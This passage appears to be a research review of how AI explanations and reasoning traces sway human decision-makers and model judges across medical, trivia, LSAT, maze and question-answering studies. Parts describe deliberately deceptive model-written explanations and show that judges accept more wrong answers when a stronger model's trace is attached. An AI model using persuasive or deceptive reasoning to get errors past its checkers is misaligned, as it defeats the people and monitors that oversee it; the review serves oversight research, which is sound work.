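The researchers preregistered the prediction that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and make their decisions less accurate. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions. With 80 people making 20 decisions in each condition, chance could produce differences of about 3 points, so the study may have missed a small effect. People followed the AI more often when they had explanations, but only the neutral style produced a statistically significant rise. The rise with the mildly persuasive style was nearly significant, and with the extreme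 style agreement fell back towards the answer-only level.

The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which readers may have recognised as a sales pitch. People also took longer to decide after reading them, although timing began only when the whole text was on the screen. The practical worry is therefore the ordinary explanations a model writes when someone simply asks for its reasons.

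Higher agreement with no gain in accuracy is slightly odd, because an AI that is right 70% of the time is worth following more often than not. If explanations had raised agreement by 5 points on right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy would have risen by 2 points. For accuracy to stay exactly level, agreement with wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as agreement with right ones. Marusich and colleagues looked for such an imbalance and found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. But that analysis was exploratory, meaning that they thought of it after planning the study, and a missing gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance, so the only confirmed result is that explanations increased agreement.

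*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a real competition, a health equity challenge for social-impact projects run by MIT Solve. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

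Across 3,002 decisions, the screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation. That figure appears to compare them with screeners who did not have AI, so it mostly measures the effect of the recommendation itself. Adding the rationale increased compliance further but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did.

Accounts of the study differ on whether screeners given rationales did better than screeners working alone. In the 2025 conference paper, both AI groups outperformed the group without AI. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which recommendations alone improved decision quality but recommendations with rationales did not. In both versions, screeners given rationales did no better than those given only recommendations, and this comparison isolates the effect of the rationale.

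Decision quality here means agreement with an independent panel of experts. By that standard, most of the harm from the rationales came through rejections. Wright reports that screeners who saw rationales were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, and that they rejected more entries the panel would have advanced. They were also less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The panel's opinion is a weaker reference than a biopsy, because nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed. If the panel shares the screeners' dislike of unusual ideas, the study may understate how many good ideas the screeners rejected.

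Lane and colleagues found that screeners agreed with the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and when they were consistent across the criteria for judging an entry. The researchers take this as a sign that people use coherence as a shortcut. It is a poor shortcut here because GPT-4 wrote the rationale for every criterion, so a single misunderstanding of a proposal could produce matching criticisms of its feasibility and its likely benefit. However, the researchers did not randomly assign consistency. When an entry had obvious faults, GPT-4 may have written consistent rationales and screeners may have readily agreed because of those faults.

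### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated explanations from links to sources, another common feature of AI answers. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. In those nine cases, their confidence averaged 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than when they agreed with a right answer.

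In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or similar two-choice questions. The researchers chose hard questions, keeping only those on which people in a pilot had scored below 50%. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (about half does). An AI called "Theta" answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly, and each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but could not search the web themselves.

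The agreement rates below are the published ones. Accuracy, *d′* and *c* follow from them.

| Theta's answer came with | Right-answer acceptance | Wrong-answer acceptance | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

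The negative values of *d′* mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the questions chosen were ones that most people guess wrong, and it would not hold for trivia in general.

Explanations made people more lenient. Averaged over the conditions with and without sources, they raised acceptance of right answers by almost 9 points and of wrong answers by almost 7, while *d′* stayed close to zero. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the rise in wrong-answer acceptance is about 2 to 11 points. In the condition without sources, that rise was only 4.6 points and could be due to chance, so the evidence of added harm depends on combining the two conditions.

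People's ratings show why they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a seven-point scale of how well each response justified its answer, explanations without sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when one might have helped. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask one 65% of the time. Adding an explanation cut this to 28%.

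Sources, by contrast, lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right answers by 6 when there was no explanation. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could often find the fact that contradicted Theta. In the earlier observation, one person accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked the sources and found that ChatGPT had the wrong number of squares.

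Of the 308 people, 189 opened no links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. But people chose whether to click, and the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Showing links also raised confidence. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 with links, although more than two-thirds of the final answers were still wrong. Links to poor or irrelevant pages could plausibly have raised confidence too, without helping people answer correctly.

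When the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why each wrong answer was right, three of the 12 explanations contradicted themselves, which the researchers had not planned. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

People accepted wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Without an explanation, the rate was about 73%, averaged over responses with and without sources. Only consistent explanations therefore increased acceptance of wrong answers, which fits the idea that coherence makes explanations persuasive.

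But only three questions supplied the contradictions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. All three explanations also revealed the right answer. The second said that skin contains more water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. The third said that the platypus is the only mammal that does not bear live young, then mentioned the echidna. Readers may therefore have been responding to the correct fact rather than to the contradiction. Even so, about 70% of the time, people agreed with an answer that its own explanation refuted.

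### Explanations written to mislead

The AI's wrong answers in the mole, prediction and competition studies were ordinary mistakes, which a model then gave reasons for. Kim and colleagues assigned ChatGPT wrong answers to defend, but left its explanations almost unchanged, including their contradictions. Someone who wants to deceive can go further by writing many explanations for a falsehood and publishing only the most convincing one.

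Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, came closer to this method. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" for false news headlines and "This is FALSE because…" for true ones. They generated five deceptive and five honest explanations for each headline, ranked them automatically to remove repetitive or irrelevant ones, and checked the facts and logic of the rest. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one deceptive and one honest explanation.

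In the experiment, 589 participants judged either headlines or trivia. They rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's feedback and could then change their ratings. In the answer-only condition, which made up half of the design, the AI called the statement true or false and gave no reason.

False labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, a little over 40% in each case. Most of the total effect therefore came from the false labels, much as most of the effect in the mole study came from the bare prediction.

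People who trusted the AI more were more easily misled by its false labels, but trust made no detectable difference to the extra effect of the explanations. A general warning to distrust AI might therefore reduce the effect of the labels without reducing the extra effect of the explanations. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably more resistant to either effect, although these analyses were exploratory. Faulty logic made the explanations less credible.

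Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and they suggest that novelty or emotional content might be responsible. A simpler possible reason is that they measured how far each rating moved, and someone who already doubts a false headline has less room to move when the AI agrees than when it says the headline is true. Unless people's first ratings were equally far from both answers, a larger movement does not show that the deceptive text was more persuasive. Comparing false labels with and without explanations avoids this problem. The researchers also preregistered that comparison, but not the one with honest explanations.

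In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately misleading explanations on 111 medical students. The students had not yet begun clinical training and answered 25 items from the US medical licensing exam, according to the commentary *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. The researchers randomly assigned 37 students to each of three groups, as EndoAI (2026) reports. One group read correct explanations, another read plausible but misleading ones, and a control group read none.

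Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it over the control group. Teng and colleagues call this an asymmetry between harm and benefit. But a significant result and a non-significant one do not establish that the two effects differ in size, because correct explanations may have had a real benefit that was too small to detect with groups of 37. Students who already know many of the answers also have more to lose from bad advice than to gain from correct help.

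The trial also had only one control group, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from the misleading argument and how much from the wrong answer it contained. Misleading explanations argue for wrong answers and correct explanations argue for right ones, so each type would need its own control group that saw only the answer. By the estimates of Danry and colleagues, the wrong answer could account for most of the harm.

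Honest errors and deliberate deception need different tests. To measure how often ordinary users will go wrong, an evaluator should use natural explanations unedited, because some will contradict themselves and give the error away. To test against a model or person trying to get a false answer accepted, the evaluator should use the most convincing of many attempts. The first test would overstate how well judges resist deception.

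### Where the studies agree and conflict

In most of these experiments, people agreed with an explained answer more often than with the same answer alone, but the explanation did not reliably help them reject the AI's errors. The physicians in the skin study were an exception to the rise in agreement. Written explanations improved their accuracy less than the prediction alone did and produced the smallest share of deferential physicians, though neither difference was statistically significant. Where agreement rose, the studies differ on whether it rose more for right or wrong answers. In the mole study, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 4.8 points and of wrong answers by 6.5. In the trivia experiment, the increases were almost 9 points for right answers and almost 7 for wrong ones. For post-hoc explanations in the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, they were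 about 14 and 4.

Showing explanations would improve overall accuracy if the AI were right more than 58% of the time in the mole study, 43% in the trivia experiment or 22% in the exam-problem experiment. These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain. Most AI systems in use would exceed them, which helps to explain why users and companies can find explanations helpful even when they lead people to accept more wrong answers. An auditor whose task is to catch the remaining errors should look at wrong-answer acceptance, which explanations either increased or did not clearly reduce in each of these experiments.

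The kind of task probably accounts for part of the conflict. An exam problem has steps a reader can follow, and even someone who cannot solve it may notice a gap. The text about a mole names features the reader has never learned to recognise, so its quality is little help in judging whether the answer is right. The choice of wrong answers matters too. On the trivia questions, most people's own guesses already matched Theta's mistakes, so the acceptance rate began at 78% and explanations had less room to raise it.

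Findings on persuasive writing also conflict. Screeners in the MIT Solve competition agreed more with persuasive rationales, but in the prediction experiment, the extremely persuasive explanations were not the ones people followed most. GPT-4's rationales for the competition differed in how good a case they made, while GPT-4o was told in the prediction experiment to write more forcefully about the same few facts. Stronger arguments may well affect readers differently from more forceful wording. Perhaps the neutral explanations worked because readers saw no attempt to influence them.

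Results on professional experience are the most mixed. The screeners in the competition included 72 experts, and rationales still increased compliance across the whole group. The physicians in the skin study seemed to resist bad advice, although their low starting accuracy makes this hard to confirm. Experience may protect people only when it lets them check the explanation. A radiologist, for example, can compare a model's reasoning with the scan. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026), step-by-step explanations made physicians more accurate than the same model's unexplained output did.

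## Human judges who can check the answer

A logic question from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, contains everything needed to answer it, so someone who picks the wrong option can in principle find the mistake by rereading the passage. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used ten of these questions and found some of the strongest evidence that a language model's explanations can help people reject its wrong answers.

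Eighty science and engineering students took part, with 20 randomly assigned to each of four groups. All of them saw the option chosen by GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, which was right on six questions and wrong on four. One group saw only that, one also saw the model's stated probability for each option, one also saw its explanations, and one also saw explanations based on a commercial LSAT guide. "Recovery" is the share of the model's wrong choices that students rejected in favour of the right option.

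| What students saw | Agreement with right predictions | Recovery from wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and GPT-5's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points, to well above the model's own 60%. About 16 points came from students accepting more of the right predictions and 8 from recovery. Students who saw only the prediction rejected more than a third of the right predictions, so they were less accurate than if they had accepted every prediction. The 20-point rise in recovery has a 95% interval of about 5 to 35 points if the judgements are treated as independent. But every student saw the same four mistakes, and other mistakes might have been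 harder to spot.

Recovery also understates how often students rejected a wrong answer, because some may have rejected it and chosen another wrong option. Students therefore accepted a wrong answer at most 52.5% of the time with GPT-5's explanations and at most 72.5% of the time with the prediction alone. The actual drop in acceptance could be larger or smaller than 20 points.

The researchers asked GPT-5 to write one or two sentences on how each of the four options related to the question or argument. A student who doubted the model's choice could compare its explanation with the one for the right option, whereas the explanations in the mole and trivia experiments supported a single answer. Covering every option may not explain the whole gain, though. The expert explanations, which came from an earlier LSAT study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), also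 covered the wrong options. Students found GPT-5's text clearer, rating it 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.7 for the experts'.

### Visual puzzles

The same paper contains two experiments on visual puzzles, with separate groups of students. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the student picks the missing panel from eight choices.

In one experiment, 27 students gave an answer, saw an AI's prediction and then saw an explanation, with a chance to revise after each. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction, then slipped to 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. When the prediction was wrong, 33.7% of answers were right both before and after the explanation. These figures combine results for written explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and heat maps from an image model.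 The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from either.

The other experiment compared separate groups totaling 100 students. Accuracy was 53.5% with the prediction alone and 57.0% with a written explanation, which is not a statistically significant gain. Students recovered from 16.2% of wrong predictions when they had written explanations and from 37.5% when they saw the model's probabilities, but the differences in recovery between groups were not significant either. The groups also solved different puzzles, and the probabilities came from a different model, so this experiment is weak evidence about which kind of help is better.

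Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit logic questions because both are in words. A reader can look up a quoted phrase in the passage, but has to translate a sentence about nested triangles back into a picture. This is plausible, but other things also changed between the experiments. The puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a weaker model than GPT-5, which miscounted the shapes in some puzzles until the researchers supplied the numbers. They also asked it to explain only the choice it thought best. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause.

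### When checking is cheaper than solving

An older account may explain part of the contrast. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that a person can solve a problem alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it, which takes no effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) only if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem alone.

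The test used mazes with four possible exits. The AI named one exit and highlighted a path to it as its explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so a person could find the error by following the path.

Highlighted paths made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest (50 by 50 squares). Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") did not help at any size. Checking them was as complex as solving the maze, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). When the researchers made the path change colour at the wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

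People also followed the AI's mistakes less often when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check of its answer is worth at most 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

Fok and Weld argued more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They compared the useful cases to computing problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. In five of the 29 earlier results they tabulated, explanations helped people and AI together outperform either alone, and all five explanations allowed verification. In three others, including the earlier LSAT study, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after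 the results were known, so the table illustrates their claim more than it tests it.

Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where the question is which one is nearest. They expected a path to the AI's chosen exit to be no use, because it doesn't show that the other exits are further away, but they expected the shortest paths to all three to help. An LSAT question also asks for the best of several options, and GPT-5's comments on all four are like showing the path to every exit. Fok and Weld had classed the written explanations in the earlier LSAT study as unverifiable. Given the GPT-5 result, either that was too pessimistic, or explanations become much easier to check when they cover the alternatives.

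A question used by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, can show what a checkable step looks like in words. It asks which statement most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark "Common sense is not so common." The remark denies that a thing has the quality in its own name, so the best match is "Jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big." Now suppose a model wrongly chooses "Good people may not necessarily have good sense" and gives one of these invented explanations:

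- Both statements deny that something has the quality in its name. Voltaire denies that common sense is common, and this option denies that good people are good.
- Both statements express a wry doubt about human judgement. They remind us that sound thinking is rarer than we would like to believe.

The reader can check the explanation about names against the option. Its claim is false, because the option denies that good people always have good *sense*, not that they are good. The reader also learns a test to apply to the other options. The explanation about human judgement is just as coherent and may be true, but nothing in the option's wording could refute it. To reject it, the reader would have to work out the pattern in Voltaire's remark unaided, which amounts to solving the question.

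### Full traces and summaries

A full reasoning trace may contain many steps a reader can check, but the reader has to find them first. Fernandes and colleagues asked 559 American adults to solve ten LSAT-style problems in a chat with an AI. One group saw only GPT-5's answers, and a second also saw a short summary of its reasoning. A third group read the full trace of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that exposes its traces, and had to press a button to see its answer. The researchers chose problems on which each model scored five out of ten.

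| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Score people thought they had achieved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People with full traces got about 0.7 fewer questions right than the answer-only group (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 1.0). All three groups thought they had got about eight right, so people with full traces overestimated themselves the most only because they scored lower. Their confidence in individual answers was not significantly higher. Summaries increased trust without improving scores, and neither format made people better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones.

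Copying the AI throughout would have earned a score of five, and the full-trace group came closest to that. In that group, 35% said the AI was their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. One person in the full-trace group found the responses "so incredibly long" that reading them properly would take too much time, and another asked the model to shorten them. But the published scores combine questions the AI got right with those it got wrong, so people may have lost marks by rejecting right answers as well as by accepting wrong ones.

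These results fit the idea that long traces take too much effort to check. (Fernandes and colleagues say the maze researchers predicted that effortful explanations reduce overreliance, but they predicted the opposite.) In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people also rated DeepSeek-R1's raw traces as more mentally demanding than summaries of them. Yet the full-trace group in the LSAT-style experiment did not report a significantly heavier workload than the others, perhaps because many of them didn't check the traces. The traces also came from a different model and the answer was hidden behind a button, so something other than length may have lowered the scores. A language model can read a long trace easily, and strong model judges do use reasoning to find errors.

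The results for summaries in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Cohen and colleagues. Both experiments used GPT-5 and similar questions, but short explanations added 2.4 correct answers out of ten in the Cohen experiment and none in the Fernandes experiment. The 95% interval for the effect of summaries in the Fernandes experiment runs from a loss of about 0.4 correct answers to a gain of about 0.2, so a large benefit is very unlikely. The effort of reading cannot explain this result, because the summaries were short.

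How fully the explanations covered the answer options might explain the difference in results. A summary recounts how the model reached its answer and need not comment on every alternative. The rewards also differed. Cohen and colleagues paid students 10 shekels for each correct answer, while Fernandes and colleagues offered a bonus for correctly guessing one's own score, which gave people no extra reason to look for the AI's mistakes. The answer-only groups also had different scores relative to the model. Cohen's students scored 48.5%, below GPT-5's 60%, so they could gain a lot just by trusting its right answers more. Fernandes's online participants already scored higher than the model.

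The effort needed to solve a problem also depends on the person, which may be why traces seemed to help only the participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment who did not already know the answer.

### Radiologists and explanation formats

Professional knowledge should also make checking easier. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each radiologist wrote a diagnosis for each of 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a standard reply with little or no explanation, a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each.

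Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those given standard replies (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The rates at which radiologists followed the advice support this conclusion only when step-by-step explanations are compared with the lists. The ranges below cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

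| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reply | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step explanations as with standard replies. Their higher accuracy with step-by-step explanations seems to have come mostly from following right diagnoses more often, and partly from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. The advantage remained after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was about 94% with step-by-step explanations and 90% with standard replies, and the effect was no longer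 significant. They note that this restriction also removes cases where the format mattered most.

The lists did worse than the step-by-step explanations, which is evidence against the idea that explaining every option helps. Both were roughly 200 words long, so reading time is unlikely to be the reason. An LSAT question always includes the right answer, but GPT-4's lists sometimes left it out. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in four of those the correct diagnosis was not on the list. A radiologist could therefore compare all five reasons carefully and still choose a wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities can look like a complete set and discourage people from thinking of others. An evaluator who shows explanations for several answers needs some reason to believe that the right one is among them.

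Experience may have protected the radiologists from being misled further by the explanations. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, as it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Fok and Weld draw on research on group problem-solving for the condition that people who cannot solve a problem must still know enough to recognise a correct solution when shown one. This condition could explain the difference between the radiologists and the students, and might also explain the apparent resistance of the physicians in the skin study by Xu and colleagues.

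Only the maze experiments deliberately varied how hard the explanation was to check while keeping its content the same. In the LSAT and radiology studies, the difficulty of checking is an interpretation added afterwards, and almost any result could be made to fit by calling helpful explanations easy to check and unhelpful ones hard. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the difficulty in a pilot, where one group solves the problems without AI and another looks for the faulty step in explanations of wrong answers. If the second group takes as long as the first, or cannot find the fault, the explanations have not made checking easier.

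## Language models as judges

A language model can read a long reasoning trace in seconds, so the effort that seemed to stop people from checking traces should be much less of an obstacle. But the model still has to recognise mistakes. Researchers have tested whether model judges can do this by giving them the same answers with and without explanations.

Setting up a model judge takes little more than a written instruction. The evaluator gives the model a question with one or two answers and asks for a verdict, a score or a choice between the two. According to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), developers use the results to grade and train models and to pick the best of several answers to one question. Without a reference answer, the judge relies only on its own knowledge and whatever text comes with the answer.

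Tan and colleagues expected a model to be a poor judge of questions it cannot reliably answer. They collected 350 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, mostly from questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. GPT-4o picked the right answer only slightly more often than it would have by guessing. It is now an old model, but the principle is still a reason to expect that judges will depend heavily on the explanation when they cannot reliably answer the question themselves.

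### Ten judges, with and without the trace

Tu and colleagues, whose paper supplied the "21 Guns" example, had Qwen3-8B answer 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (short factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). Ten model judges (six for MATH500) assessed the answers with and without the reasoning trace. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. A rejection may therefore indicate only uncertainty about the answer.

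The paper reports "overconfidence", the share of all answers that were wrong and that the judge accepted. Dividing this by the share of answers that were wrong gives wrong-answer acceptance. On Natural Questions, 76.8% of the answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B had an overconfidence of 38.2% when it judged without traces, so it accepted 38.2/76.8, or about 50%, of the wrong answers. The table gives the converted rates for all ten judges, with *d′* calculated from them. The first figure in each cell is without the trace and the second is with it.

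| Judge | Wrong-answer acceptance | Right-answer acceptance | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% | 0.53 → 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% → 81% | 84% → 94% | 1.01 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 80% | 95% → 94% | 0.96 → 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GLM-4-32B | 61% → 83% | 97% → 99% | 1.53 → 1.41 |
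| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

All seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak accepted more wrong answers when they saw the trace. The three strong judges did not, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted far fewer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use a trace as evidence. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B gave 1958 as the year Toyota first came to the United States, but the reference answer is 1957. Its trace mentioned that some sources give 1957 but dismissed them, so a judge that read it had a good reason for doubt that the answer alone did not provide.

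However, Claude also went from rejecting about 9% of the right answers to rejecting about 44%. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy by rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong. If half the answers had been right, Claude's accuracy at the same acceptance rates would have fallen from 81% without traces to 74% with them. DeepSeek's would still have risen, from 73% to 76%.

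All ten judges had a lower *d′* with the trace. There were only 116 right answers, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance. The judges also all read the same traces, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across ten separate experiments would be. Still, the results are much better evidence that strong judges became stricter than that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The HotpotQA results suggest the same: with traces, DeepSeek accepted 7% of wrong answers, down from 16%, but rejected 68% of right answers, up from 38%.

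### How easy questions flatter a lenient judge

On GSM8K the base rate had the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of these problems correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94%. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, its accuracy rose from 75.2% without traces to 94.6% with them, but it also accepted more of the wrong answers. Of the 30 wrong answers among the 500, it accepted 12 without traces and 26 with them.

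Claude accepted 11 of the 30 wrong answers that came with traces, but it also rejected about 30% of the right ones, so its accuracy was only 70%.

Tu and colleagues removed this distortion by selecting 70 right and 70 wrong answers to the competition problems. On this balanced set, traces lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%, because it accepted 84% of the wrong answers, up from 53%. GPT-4o was by far the best judge on the set, but its accuracy also fell, from 95.7% to 90.0%.

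### Mistakes by a stronger model

The strong judges' caution disappeared when a stronger model wrote the traces. Tu and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test with answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% of the questions correctly. The table shows how often judges accepted wrong answers, first without the trace and then with it.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers |
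|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

Without traces, these judges accepted fewer of DeepSeek's wrong answers than of Qwen3-8B's, so the difference came from the traces and not from unusually convincing answers. Claude also rejected more of DeepSeek's right answers when it saw the traces (22%, up from 8%), so greater leniency cannot explain its result. Its *d′* fell from about 2.6 to 0.4.

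Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces looked plausible and well structured even when they were wrong. They did not measure this, but other work makes it more credible. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that model judges miss more errors as the answering model improves, and that weaker models more often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which make their answers easy to reject. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at identifying errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two. An auditor who tests a judge on a weak model's mistakes will therefore probably overestimate how well the judge can check a strong model's work.

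A judge might also favour reasoning because it wrote the reasoning itself. Tu and colleagues tested this by asking three Qwen3 models to answer questions and then immediately judge their own answers. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers this way. As a separate judge of the same answers, it accepted 61.7% with the reasoning trace and 53.7% without it. The 14B model showed the same pattern, which suggests that reading the trace matters more than knowing who wrote it. The 32B model differed, accepting 79.5% of its own answers, fewer than it accepted as a separate judge with the trace (83.9%) or without it (85.1%).

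### What in a trace moves the judge

To see what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to Qwen3-8B's traces, including one about the Earth orbiting the Sun once every 365 days and one about adults typically having 206 bones. They aimed to make the traces less fluent but no less accurate. The table shows the share of all answers that four of the judges each accepted. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were right.

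| Judge | No trace | Original trace | Sentences at the start | Sentences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Tu and colleagues take the drops as evidence that natural fluency helps a trace to persuade, but the experiment doesn't isolate fluency. The added sentences read as smoothly as the rest, but they make the trace longer and less relevant. A fact about bones at the start or end of reasoning about a music video also suggests that the model has malfunctioned. A judge might reject the answer for any of these reasons. Testing fluency alone would require keeping every claim in the trace but wording it more clumsily.

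The judges didn't necessarily get better at finding errors either. DeepSeek accepted only 1% of all answers when the sentences came first, so it must have rejected about 98% of the right ones, although the published results for this experiment don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Making the sentences false usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more falsehoods had no consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted 7.8% of answers when three statements were supposed to be false and 23.4% when all were. The wording may partly explain this, since in the paper's appendix the version labelled as having three false statements has four, and the "all wrong" version has three.

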